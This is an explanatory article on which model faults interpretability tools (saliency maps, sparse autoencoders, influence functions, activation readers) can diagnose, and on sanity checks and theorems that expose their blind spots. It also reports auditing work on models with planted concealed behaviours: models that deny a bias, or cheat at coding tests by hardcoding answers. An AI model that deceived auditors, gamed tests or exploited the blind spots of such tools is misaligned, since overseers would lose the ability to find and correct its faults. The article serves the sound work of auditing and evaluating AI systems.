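# Predicting which model failures an interpretability tool can diagnose

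## What does it mean for an interpretability tool to diagnose a failure?

An interpretability tool is any method that uses an AI model's inputs, outputs or internal activity to explain why the model behaves as it does. Developers and outside auditors use these tools to look for faults, but a tool that exposes one kind of fault can be useless for finding another. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) asked "which explanation methods are effective for which classes of model bugs?" They defined a bug as a defect in training or prediction that makes a model give wrong answers or learn associations that lead to errors. They sorted bugs by whether the defect was in the training data, the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), or the input at the time of use. In their experiments on image classifiers, the same tools did well on some bugs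 and badly on others.

Their scheme covers only models that learn from labelled examples. It does not capture some of the ways a chatbot can go wrong, such as quietly favouring one country's interests in policy discussions and denying this when asked. The broader term "failure class" means a group of model faults with a common source or form, such as reliance on an irrelevant cue, mislabelled training data or a concealed behaviour.

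Before running a tool, an auditor needs to know which classes of fault it can diagnose, because the output alone can't establish whether the model is faulty. If nothing looks wrong, the model may be sound or the tool may be unable to detect that class of fault, and an apparent fault may be real or produced by the tool. Distinguishing these cases requires a record of how the tool performed on models whose condition was already known.

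A poorly chosen tool can also make diagnosis worse. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an investigator agent, a language model that questions another model and reports what it thinks is wrong, could find hidden behaviours in 56 target models. With ordinary chat access, the agent named the right behaviour in 35.5% of runs. Adding a tool that pushes the target's internal activity towards honesty lowered this to 22.3%. With this tool, targets often admitted to misconduct they did not engage in, and the agent followed these false leads.

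### Four diagnostic tasks

The word "diagnose" can refer to at least four tasks: confirming a suspected fault, finding an unsuspected one, explaining the cause of a known one, and showing that no fault is present. A tool's success at one of these tasks is weak evidence that it will succeed at another.

Confirmation starts from a hypothesis, such as that an image classifier's verdict "zebra" depends on stripes. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) presents a method for testing such hypotheses with concept activation vectors. An auditor collects pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures, and runs both through the network. Each layer turns its input into a list of numbers, called activations. The auditor then trains a linear classifier to separate a layer's activations for the striped pictures from those for the random ones. The concept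 activation vector is the direction perpendicular to the boundary between them. The method then calculates the fraction of zebra pictures for which a tiny shift of the activations in that direction would raise the "zebra" score.

Any set of pictures, even a meaningless one, yields a vector. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with fresh random pictures, and drop any concept whose scores do not differ reliably from 0.5. This guards against one kind of false alarm, but it does not help an auditor who suspects the wrong concept. If the classifier relies on savannah grass, a test for stripes will not reveal it.

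Finding an unsuspected fault requires a tool that can reveal something its user did not think to look for. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. People can often label an entry (a "feature") by reading the texts that activate it. An auditor can therefore see which features are active without naming any concept beforehand. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) argues that the disappointing results for these autoencoders come from tasks in which the concept is known in advance, and that the better results come from tasks in which the tool has to supply the concept. If this is right, a benchmark that tests for known concepts can lead people to discard a tool that is good at discovering unknown ones.

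Explaining a cause begins with a fault already in view. Training-point ranking orders the training examples by their responsibility for a given output, and Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, showed how to do this without retraining the model once for each example. Their formula estimates how the error on a test case t changes when a training example z gets slightly more weight:

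influence(z, t) = −∇L(t)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here L is the error (the loss), and ∇L is its gradient, the direction in which a small parameter change raises the error on that example fastest. H is the curvature of the average training loss, which reflects how much a parameter change would raise the loss on the rest of the data.

Koh and Liang tried this on a model that predicts whether diabetic patients will return to hospital. Of the 24 children under ten in the data, 3 had been readmitted. They deleted 20 of the children who had not, which left 3 readmissions among 4 children, and the retrained model misclassified many children in the test set. Ranking the training examples by their influence on the prediction for one misclassified child exposed the problem, because the four remaining children were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next examples. Inspecting the model's learned weights did not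 expose it, since 14 of the 127 input features had a larger weight than the one marking a patient as a child.

Language models are harder to diagnose than that small statistical model with its stark defect. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2-type models with and without the sentences that contain a particular grammatical construction or fact, then checked whether influence functions identified those sentences. The top-ranked examples were relevant on average but did not always contain the construction or fact, so an auditor who assumes they are the cause will sometimes be wrong.

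Unlike the other three tasks, showing that no fault is present takes more than a single output. The claim rests on the tool having revealed no fault, so its strength depends on how often the tool would reveal one if it were present.

### The other families of tools

Researchers call a tool black-box if it uses only a model's inputs and outputs, and white-box if it reads or changes the internals. Careful prompting is black-box. Concept activation, sparse autoencoders and influence functions are white-box, as are most of the tools below.

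Feature attribution, also called saliency, gives each part of an input a score meant to show how much it mattered to the output. For an image, the scores form a heat map over the pixels. The simplest version uses the gradient, which measures how much the output would change if a pixel changed slightly.

Several tools turn a language model's activations into words. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) calls these tools readers and compares three of them. The simplest is the logit lens. A language model's final step converts the last layer's activations into a score for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary. The logit lens applies the same conversion to an earlier layer's activations to show which tokens would score highest if the computation stopped there.

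An activation oracle is a language model that takes another model's activations and a plain-English question as input, and answers the question. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) tested theirs on 20 models that give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, a large gain over the 4% achieved by the best earlier white-box method, but it still failed in most cases.

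A natural-language autoencoder describes an activation without being asked a question about it. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two models together. One writes a description of an activation, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction. When an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian, the descriptions kept referring to a user whose first language was Russian, well before any Russian appeared in the answer. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which prompts had been translated into English but the answers had not. The descriptions also contain invented details, such as the name of a specific king when the text mentions only his dynasty. Fraser-Taliente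 and colleagues give more weight to themes that recur across neighbouring words than to single details, which reduces false alarms but does not eliminate them.

An auditor uses a steering vector to change a model's activations, then observes the effect on its output. One method subtracts the model's activations on dishonest answers from those on honest ones and adds the difference to its activations as it writes. This is the honesty tool that misled the agent in AuditBench.

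Model diffing compares a model with its predecessor to find what a round of training changed. The logit lens and activation oracles can both take the difference between two models' activations as input. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) describes another option from earlier work, the crosscoder, which is a relative of the sparse autoencoder that can identify features belonging to only one of the two models. Model diffing requires access to the predecessor, which an outside auditor may not have.

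### Planting a fault on purpose

Researchers need models with known faults to measure how often a tool is right. They usually make them by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller, chosen set of data. A language model with a behaviour planted for testing is called a model organism. Papers in this literature repeatedly use three ways of planting the behaviour.

Transcript distillation trains the model on chats in which the assistant displays the behaviour. For each behaviour, Sheshadri and colleagues used 3,000 such chats, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones to keep the model's other behaviour normal. Synthetic document fine-tuning trains the model on texts that describe the behaviour. The same team generated 40,000 documents about fictional evaluations in which the model had behaved in the chosen way, and the model adopted that behaviour after training on them. Direct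 preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected, and makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the other. For example, if the behaviour is a preference for Italian food, the preferred answer might recommend risotto.

How a fault gets into a model affects what a test measures. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) planted the same behaviours by several methods and adjusted the training so that each version showed its behaviour about equally often. The success of white-box tools still varied widely between versions. Researchers therefore need to report both what the fault is and how it got into the model.

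### Detection rate, false alarm rate and coverage

Two numbers describe a tool's performance on a failure class. The detection rate is the share of models with the fault that a given user correctly diagnoses using the tool. The false alarm rate is the share of models without the fault for which the tool's output suggests the fault is present.

Whether a tool diagnoses a failure depends partly on its user, who may see the evidence without drawing the right conclusion. One AuditBench target model cheats at impossible programming problems by hardcoding the answers to the tests. A sparse autoencoder surfaced relevant features about the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the investigator agents kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. The audit failed, so the case counts as a miss even though the tool produced a clue. Both rates also depend on the task. Concept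 activation can have a high detection rate for confirming that a model relies on stripes, but almost none for discovering that reliance.

Coverage is the set of failure classes for which someone has measured both rates and found them good enough for the decision at hand. The figures in this table are invented.

| Failure class | Tool A: detection rate | Tool A: false alarm rate | Tool B: detection rate | Tool B: false alarm rate |
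|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliance on an irrelevant cue | 95% | 5% | 60% | 5% |
| Mislabelled training data | 75% | 10% | 60% | 10% |
| Concealed behaviour | 10% | 10% | 60% | 10% |
| Average | 60% | 8% | 60% | 8% |

The two tools have identical averages, but Tool A is excellent on irrelevant cues and useless on concealed behaviour, where it flags sound models as often as faulty ones. If a decision requires a detection rate of at least 70% and a false alarm rate of at most 10%, Tool A covers irrelevant cues and mislabelled data, while Tool B covers nothing. For a first screen that needs only 50% detection, Tool B covers all three classes, while Tool A still misses concealed behaviour. A tool's coverage also excludes any class it hasn't been tested on, however well it does on similar classes.

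The average also depends on which models the test's designers included, because each class counts in proportion to its share of the test models. If eight models in ten rely on an irrelevant cue and the other two classes supply one each, Tool A's average detection rate is 84.5%. If eight in ten have a concealed behaviour instead, the same tool averages 25%. Tool B averages 60% in both cases.

Real results show the same pattern. In one AuditBench condition, the agent could read conversations that Petri, an automated auditing program, had already held with the target. With these conversations, the agent recognised models that defer to users' mistakes in 41 of 64 runs, against 17 without them. For models that withhold information to protect animals, it succeeded in 37 of 64 runs with the conversations and 60 without. An auditor who looked only at the overall success rates, 30.9% with Petri's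 conversations and 35.5% for plain chat, would leave Petri out despite its advantage on the first behaviour. These figures are also only detection rates. Every target has a planted behaviour, and the agent may offer ten guesses, of which only one has to be right, so wrong guesses aren't penalised and the success rate doesn't measure false alarms.

A single tool can even get better at diagnosing one class of failure while getting worse at another. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) scored natural language autoencoders on separate auditing tasks, including spotting when a hint had misled a model and catching a silent fabrication. All the scores rose early in training, but some of the auditing scores fell with extended training. A developer who keeps the version with the best average score may therefore keep one that has become worse at detecting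 the fault an auditor is looking for.

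## Can a simple test rule a tool out before it is used?

Measuring a tool's detection and false alarm rates takes many models with known faults, but a simpler test can rule out some tools using only one network and a copy of it with scrambled weights. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced this test for saliency methods. A network's weights hold what it has learned, so a saliency map that stays the same when the weights change can't help anyone find a fault in them.

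### The 2018 sanity checks

The first check randomises the weights. The researchers took a trained image classifier, computed the saliency map for a picture, replaced the weights of the top layer (the one nearest the output) with random numbers, and computed the map again. They randomised the next layer down as well, and continued until no trained weights remained. For Inception v3, a classifier trained on the ImageNet photo collection, this took 17 steps. They also randomised one layer at a time, leaving the rest intact, to see which layers each method depends on.

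The other check randomises the training data. Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels, so that a handwritten 3 might be labelled 8, and trained a new network until it got more than 95% of these examples right. A network can do this only by memorising them, and it does no better than guessing on new images. They then compared this network's maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. They give the example of CT scans, where an explanation that stays the same when the network is trained on randomly assigned diagnoses does not explain how a scan relates to its diagnosis.

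Both checks need a measure of how alike two maps are. Spearman rank correlation orders the pixels of each map by score and compares the two orders. It is 1 if the orders are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. The researchers calculated it with the signs of the scores, since a pixel can count for or against a class, and again without them. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares small patches at the same position in the two maps. For a patch with mean m and variance v in one map, and mean n and variance w in the other:

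SSIM = (2mn + k₁)/(m² + n² + k₁) × (2c + k₂)/(v + w + k₂)

Here c is the covariance, which is high when the same pixels are bright in both patches, and k₁ and k₂ are constants set by the range of possible values. Identical patches score 1. To calibrate the measures, the team compared gradient maps for 50 ImageNet pictures against random noise. Both measures were within 0.001 of zero, so a score well above zero reflects a real resemblance.

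Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the checks. Grad-CAM uses gradients at the last convolutional layer to produce a coarse map of the regions that raised a class's score. Guided Backprop and Guided Grad-CAM failed. Guided Backprop computes the gradient but discards negative values on the way back through the network, which gives cleaner pictures. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the Guided Backprop and Grad-CAM maps together. In the weight check, the maps from these two methods did not change on any architecture or dataset, however many layers the team randomised. For example, when the team used Guided Backprop on a network that estimates a child's age from a bone X-ray, the map from a network with completely random weights was virtually indistinguishable from the original.

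Two other methods, gradient × input and integrated gradients, gave mixed results. The first multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value, and the second does something similar with gradients averaged along a path from a blank image to the real one. When the team kept the signs, the rank correlation for both methods fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. When it dropped them, the correlation stayed high, as did SSIM, and a viewer could still make out the bird in the photo after several randomization steps. Multiplying by the pixel values keeps the image visible in the map even when the gradient is meaningless. An auditor who judges these maps by eye could easily mistake one from a randomized network for a sensible explanation.

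Adebayo and colleagues noticed that the failed maps look much like the output of an edge detector, a classical image filter that uses no trained model. To see why, they analyzed a tiny network that slides one 3×3 filter over the image, sets negative results to zero and adds up the rest. The gradient at a pixel is the sum of the filter weights applied to that pixel wherever the filter's result was positive. The same weights contribute at every pixel in a uniform region, so the gradient is constant there, but it changes at an edge because different weights contribute. Edges therefore appear in the map whatever the filter's weights are, even if they are random.

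A failed check rules a tool out for particular tasks. Every explanation method has invariances, which are changes to the model or data that don't affect its output, and it is unfit for any task that depends on detecting those changes. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applies this rule to networks that locate objects in a picture, concluding that a method won't help to debug the model if its maps stay similar after randomisation. Sometimes the invariance follows from the method's formula, and several popular methods have been proved to ignore a network's upper layers.

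### The confounding objection

A map can also stay the same because the test images are too easy. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that each handwritten digit in MNIST, one of the 2018 datasets, is alone on a blank background. A random network responds to the digit because there is nothing else in the image, so a good map highlights the digit for both the trained network and the random one. ImageNet photos, which usually show one centred object, may have the same problem.

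Yona and Greenfeld describe this as confounding. The choice of task determines what the trained network learns, and it also determines which images the researchers use for the maps. A comparison on a single task therefore mixes the effect of the weights with the effect of the images. Their remedy is to average over several tasks in which the same image could appear:

effect(x) = Σₜ [S(x; Mₜ) − S(x; M′)] × P(t | x)

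S(x; Mₜ) is the map for image x from a network trained on task t, S(x; M′) is the map from a random network, and P(t | x) is the probability of the task given the image. The 2018 check corresponds to using only the natural task.

They then built tasks in which a trained network has to use different parts of the image than a random one would. In one, they deleted the bottom half of the digit in half of the MNIST images and trained a network to detect the deletion. For an intact digit, this network's Guided Backprop map clearly differed from the random network's. In another, they paired small ImageNet pictures, such as an espresso beside a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object from the first of two groups. Its accuracy was about 77%. Guided Backprop highlighted only the espresso for this network, but both pictures for a random one. Plain gradients did equally well.

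So Guided Backprop is not always independent of the model. The evidence is a set of example maps without similarity scores, but a few clear counterexamples are enough to refute a universal claim. Yona and Greenfeld still accept that nobody should debug a model with a method that is independent of it. They object that the check, when done carefully, is so easy to pass that it hardly distinguishes between existing methods.

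The practical warning from 2018 also still holds, in a narrower form. If a method gives the same map for an ordinary classifier of single-object photos as for a random network, the map is no evidence that the classifier learned anything, whether the cause is the method or the photos. This result applies to a method used on a certain kind of image, so an auditor should run the check on images like those in the audit.

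### Noise can pass

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) found the opposite problem in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. If two maps are independent noise, their covariance c is zero, and the second factor of SSIM shrinks to k₂/(v + w + k₂), which is close to zero when the maps vary a lot. A method that returned random numbers would therefore look extremely sensitive to the weights. Plain gradients are noisy in deep networks, so part of their good score may come from the noise.

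They also argue that a faithful map should sometimes stay partly the same. Randomising only the top layers leaves the lower layers unchanged. If those lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, nothing above them can, and the lake should stay dark in the map. Some networks also have skip connections, which carry activations around a layer unchanged. In ResNet-34, which has these connections, the class scores before and after randomising a layer were still correlated, so faithful explanations of them should also be similar. This argument covers the early steps of the 2018 procedure, but not the X-ray example, in which every weight was random.

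Binder and colleagues compared the checks with an occlusion test, which replaces the regions a map ranks highest with a blurred copy and records how the classifier's score changes. Guided Backprop did substantially better than plain gradients and integrated gradients, reversing the 2018 order. This means researchers shouldn't rank methods by how much their maps change in the checks. It doesn't make Guided Backprop a good diagnostic tool, because a map that mostly traces the outline of the main object could do well on the occlusion test for almost any competent classifier.

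Passing this test shows only that a classifier's saliency maps depend on its weights, and they could do so in a way that has little to do with how the classifier reaches its decisions. Some still conclude more from a pass. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) introduces an image classifier with built-in saliency maps and randomises it layer by layer. The maps change a great deal, and the paper takes this as a sign that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees".

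### Random language models

The same idea applies to tools that read a language model's activations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a neuroscience study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found apparent brain responses because they had not corrected for the number of statistical tests. The equivalent test in AI is to run a tool on a network with no learned mechanism and see whether the tool reports one.

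The paper turns this into a significance test. Researchers apply the tool to the trained model and to B copies with random weights, then calculate

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well as the trained model) / (B + 1)

With 100 copies, the smallest possible p is 1/101, or about 0.01.

Probes are simple classifiers trained to predict a property of a text from a model's activations. One experiment trained them on BERT, an early language model, to predict whether film reviews were positive. Probes on every layer did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on copies of BERT with randomized layers. When the probes predicted parts of speech instead, only those on the middle layers beat the ones on the random copies. Random layers preserve much of the information already in the words, so a probe can detect a concept that the model did not compute.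 An auditor's probe for hostility, for example, may be picking up hostile words in the prompt.

Some findings pass the test. In Pythia-160m, a small open language model, experimenters trained probes to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. Probes on the word embeddings, the model's initial representations of tokens, already explained about 45% of the variation. Passing the embeddings through random layers reduced this to about 38% at the last layer. Probes on the trained model's final layers did significantly better than those on the random layers, so training had added something.

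#### Sparse autoencoders on untrained models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran this kind of comparison on sparse autoencoders. They trained autoencoders on the activations of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, with each model in five conditions. The first was the normal trained model, and the second was the model at the start of training. In the third and fourth, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance, either keeping or replacing the word embeddings. The fifth was a control that kept the trained weights but gave each token a new random embedding every time it appeared, which removes any consistent link between words and activations.

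The autoencoders were scored on how well people could, in principle, label their features, with a language model standing in for the people. The language model read texts that activated a feature and wrote a description of it. It then used the description to judge whether the tokens marked in a set of examples were the ones that activated the feature. The score is the probability that it ranks a correctly marked example above an incorrectly marked one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

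In many settings, the trained and random models scored about the same, while the control stayed near chance. Heap and colleagues print two randomly sampled features for each of eight layers of the largest model. The 16 scores average 0.85 for the trained model and 0.84 for the model at the start of training. One feature in a randomised model responded to the word "vegetables" and scored 0.96. The sample is small, but it agrees with their curves for 100 features per layer. The gap was wider in the smaller models, and Heap and colleagues cite earlier work in which such scores did distinguish trained from random single-layer networks.

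Heap and colleagues found that the features themselves differed in how widely their activity was spread over different tokens. In the last three sampled layers of the trained model, the printed features have spreads between 0.42 and 0.74. None of the 16 from the untrained model exceeds 0.16, because each responds to only one token or a few. A feature for the word "vegetables" is easy to describe, so it earns a high score, but an auditor could learn everything it reveals by searching the text for the word. The team's conclusion is about the metric, not that autoencoders find nothing extra in trained models. Their measure of spread is evidence that autoencoders do find something extra there.

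#### Autoencoders with random parts

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised parts of the sparse autoencoder and left the language model unchanged. A sparse autoencoder's encoder decides which features are active, and its decoder gives each feature a direction in the space of activations. The team trained three versions of the autoencoder for two open models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B. One version had a random decoder that never changed, another had a random encoder that never changed, and the third had a "soft-frozen" decoder whose directions had to stay close to their random starting points (cosine similarity of at least 0.8).

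The table gives their results for one type of autoencoder on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Explained variance measures how well the autoencoder rebuilds the activations. Probing accuracy measures how well the single best feature identifies a concept such as sentiment or programming language; guessing gives 0.5. The editing score measures whether changing features can alter one fact, such as which country Paris is in, without changing others.

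| Autoencoder | Explained variance | Probing accuracy | Editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Frozen random decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The soft-frozen version scored 0.88 and the fully trained one 0.90 on a test of how well a language model could describe their features. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the random baselines "match" full training and that the usual metrics are not enough to establish that an autoencoder has found meaningful features.

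The word "match" overstates the result, because across both models the fully trained autoencoders were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. The soft-frozen decoder is also not entirely random. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to a direction at right angles to that starting point. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional space typically have a similarity of only about 0.02, so the decoder can still learn a lot within this limit. The fully frozen versions are a cleaner comparison, and on this layer they are clearly worse at editing. Their probing accuracy is more troubling, because with 73,728 random directions to choose from, one will often line up with a concept by chance. Finding a feature that tracks a concept is therefore weak evidence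 that the autoencoder learned that concept.

Korznikov and colleagues describe their work as a critique of evaluation methods, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". They propose that anyone with a new autoencoder also train the random versions and report the gap on each metric. For an auditor, the useful number is how far a tool exceeds its random baseline on a task similar to their own.

### From randomisation to classes of fault

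The firmest prediction from these tests is about damaged weights, such as a layer that has lost its trained values. If a map stays the same when researchers randomise a layer, it will also stay the same on similar images when an accident randomises that layer. A pass, when the map does change, is less informative because the researchers can compare the new map with one from the healthy network, whereas an auditor usually has only the map from the suspect network and must decide whether it looks wrong.

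A map that fails the label check, by staying the same after someone shuffles every training label, is very unlikely to reveal a few hundred wrong labels. Passing the check doesn't show that a map will reveal them, because it can change completely when all the labels are wrong but show no visible change when 5% are.

The standard checks are poor predictors of whether a tool can diagnose reliance on an irrelevant cue. A classifier that uses the background and one that uses the object are both fully trained, and the tool has to distinguish them. The two-picture task of Yona and Greenfeld is closer to this problem because they knew which picture the network had to use, and Guided Backprop identified it despite its failure in 2018. The 2018 result alone is therefore not enough reason to reject a tool for this class of failure, but success with two separate objects may not extend to a faint cue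 spread over the whole image.

Neither check varies the input, so they can't predict anything about faults that arise when a sound model is given an unusual image. They also can't establish that an explanation is the only one that fits. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a network in which two internal units both copy the input, and the output is on if either unit is on. An explanation that mentions only the first unit predicts the network's ordinary output perfectly, and so does one that mentions only the second. If an auditor disables the first unit as a repair, the behaviour will continue. Forcing each unit on in turn would reveal the problem, but comparing the network with a random copy wouldn't.

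Concealed behaviours are the hardest failures to draw conclusions about. A random language model has no concealed behaviour and differs from a trained one in almost every respect, whereas a model with a planted behaviour may differ only slightly from the model it was made from. A tool could easily tell trained models from random ones and still miss the planted behaviour. Sparse autoencoders raise a more specific concern, because a behaviour that appears only in unusual circumstances may depend on features that are rarely active. Korznikov and colleagues also trained autoencoders on artificial data built from 3,200 known features, some far more common than others. Three of the four designs recovered only 7–9% of the features, and the fourth recovered 43%. All four mostly found the common features, although they explained about 71% of the variance.

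Rare features can also be unreliable even after an autoencoder has found them. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, checked whether features active on a text stayed active on paraphrases of it. In their largest autoencoder for GPT-2, common features stayed active about 96% of the time and rare ones about 59%. Allowing more features to be active at once improved reconstruction but made the rare ones less stable.

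A more relevant baseline for a concealed behaviour would be the same model before it acquired the behaviour. If the tool's output is much the same for both versions, there is little reason to expect it to expose the behaviour in an audit. But this comparison requires a model whose fault is already known, a requirement the randomisation test was meant to avoid.

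## Can a tool's blind spots be derived from its mathematics?

Some blind spots follow from the formula a tool uses, so finding them doesn't require a faulty model. Feature attribution is the best-studied case, because its methods are short, explicit calculations. Researchers have proved that some methods lose information from a network's upper layers, that others can't reliably show how a model responds to small changes in its input, and that no method is accurate for every kind of change.

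### Rules that lose the upper layers

Many attribution methods start with the score for one class, such as "cat", and divide it among the units of each layer in turn, working back from the output to the pixels. A unit's share is called its relevance. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2020) showed that one popular rule for dividing relevance discards most of what the upper layers contribute.

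This rule, called z⁺, counts only positive contributions. If unit i has activation hᵢ and feeds unit j in the layer above with weight wⱼᵢ, then i receives this fraction of j's relevance:

Zᵢⱼ = max(0, wⱼᵢhᵢ) / Σₖ max(0, wⱼₖhₖ)

The fractions for each layer form a matrix with no negative entries, and multiplying the starting scores by all these matrices gives the map. Sixt and colleagues proved that a long product of such matrices approaches a rank-one matrix, which turns every starting vector into a multiple of the same vector. The multiple only affects the map's overall scale, which the software removes when it normalises the map for display. The displayed map is then the same whatever scores the upper layers pass down.

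For example, suppose every layer has two units and the matrix

A = [[2, 1], [1, 2]]

(The z⁺ rule would also divide each entry by 3, but this changes only the scale.) The vector is (1, 0) if all the relevance starts on the first unit and (0, 1) if it all starts on the second. One layer turns these into (2, 1) and (1, 2), and five layers turn them into (122, 121) and (121, 122). The first unit now has 50.2% of the relevance in the first case and 49.8% in the second, so the map barely depends on where the relevance started.

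Each multiplication replaces the columns of the product with positive mixtures of the old columns. A mixture of two vectors points somewhere between them, so the columns stay inside a cone that never widens. The proof shows that the widest angle between the columns shrinks to zero if the layer matrices settle towards a limit with no column of zeros and no two perpendicular columns. Real networks have a finite number of layers, so the speed of convergence matters too. When Sixt and colleagues simulated random non-negative matrices the size of those in VGG-16, an image classifier with 16 weight layers, the columns became identical to within rounding error after seven multiplications.

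Negative entries can prevent this. If A is [[2, −1], [1, 2]] instead, five layers turn (1, 0) into (−38, 41) and (0, 1) into (−41, −38), which are still at right angles. But negative entries don't always prevent it, as the results for different methods show. In the table, LRP stands for layer-wise relevance propagation, a family of rules for dividing relevance.

| Method | Loses the upper layers? | Reason |
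|---|---|---|
| Deep Taylor Decomposition, LRP-α1β0, Excitation Backprop | Yes | They use the z⁺ rule |
| LRP-α2β1 | Yes, in tests | It includes negative contributions but gives positive ones twice the weight |
| PatternNet, PatternAttribution | Yes, in tests | Their matrices strongly favour one direction |
| Guided Backprop, Deconvnet, RectGrad | Yes, in tests | They discard negative or small values on the way down, which has a similar effect by a different route |
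| DeepLIFT | No | It lets positive and negative relevance influence each other |
| LRP-z | No | It keeps the signs, and in standard ReLU networks it equals gradient × input |

Sixt and colleagues tested the methods on the classifiers VGG-16 and ResNet-50, using 200 ImageNet photos. For each photo, they compared the map for the correct class with the map for a random class. The two maps had a structural similarity very close to 1 for the affected methods, compared with 0.4 to 0.8 for the others. They also altered DeepLIFT so that positive and negative relevance could no longer mix, and it then failed as the theory predicts. This is good evidence that they found the cause of the failure.

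An affected method can't show which parts of a photo support "cat" and which support "dog", and it will miss a fault confined to the last layers, such as two swapped class labels. It can still reveal a fault that changed the lower layers. Training had shaped the whole network in Yona and Greenfeld's two-picture task, which may be why Guided Backprop highlighted the right object. Sixt and colleagues also confirmed a bug in the 2018 sanity-check code that kept Guided Backprop's maps identical when the early layers were random. Their tests support the 2018 result for the upper layers, but the claim that the maps stay the same when the entire network is randomised is now doubtful.

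The theorem doesn't rule out the versions of LRP that researchers now use on language models. These commonly use the ε rule for linear layers, as *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) describes. The ε rule is LRP-z with a small adjustment to avoid dividing by numbers near zero, so it keeps negative relevance. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) computes it as the input multiplied by a modified gradient.

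In image models, multiplying by the input keeps the picture visible in the map, as the 2018 checks showed. *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification* (Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues, 2021) reports that removing this multiplication from integrated gradients cut the similarity between maps from trained and randomised networks by almost half. The multiplication did little harm in a text classifier, where each word's score is a sum over hundreds of numbers that have no picture-like structure, and positive and negative terms tend to cancel. A blind spot found in image models may therefore not exist in text models, even for the same formula.

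### Attributions that add up

SHAP and integrated gradients avoid the rank-one collapse. SHAP scores a feature by the average change in the output when it is added to different subsets of the other features. Both methods compare the input with a baseline, which may be a single input, such as a black image, or a whole dataset. Developers often trust these methods because they satisfy axioms, properties that seem desirable in any attribution. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that two of these axioms, completeness and linearity, together make a method unreliable for some common tasks.

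An attribution is complete if the scores φ for the p features add up to the difference between the model's output for the input x and its average output over the baseline:

φ₁ + … + φₚ = f(x) − E[f(X)]

A feature attribution method is linear if, for any model that is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, it gives each feature the same score it would give if that feature's function were the whole model.

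The models f(x) = x and g(x) = x − sin(2πx) each have a single feature. Both output 0 at a baseline of 0 and 1 at an input of 1, so any complete method gives the feature an attribution of 1 in both. But at the input, the slope of f is 1 and the slope of g is 1 − 2π, or about −5.28. Raising the feature from 1 to 1.05 raises f by 0.05 and lowers g by about 0.26. If the output were a loan score and the feature were income, an applicant who saw the positive attribution might try to earn slightly more, which would lower their score under g.

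The theorem extends this to models with many features. Suppose a user wants to know which of two behaviours a model has when one feature changes by up to δ, such as whether the output rises or falls. The user sees only the attribution. Specificity is the probability of correctly accepting the first behaviour, and sensitivity is the probability of correctly detecting the second, each calculated for the model on which the user does worst. For every complete and linear method, and every way of reading its scores,

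specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A user who ignores the attribution and flips a coin gets 0.5 for both, which reaches this limit. So the attribution can't guarantee better results than guessing.

The theorem has two conditions. The first is that the feature can vary continuously around the input and the baseline includes values outside the range the user is asking about. The second is that the set of possible models is rich enough to combine either behaviour inside that range with simple, piecewise linear behaviour outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size meet the second condition, but linear models don't, and most attribution methods describe linear models correctly.

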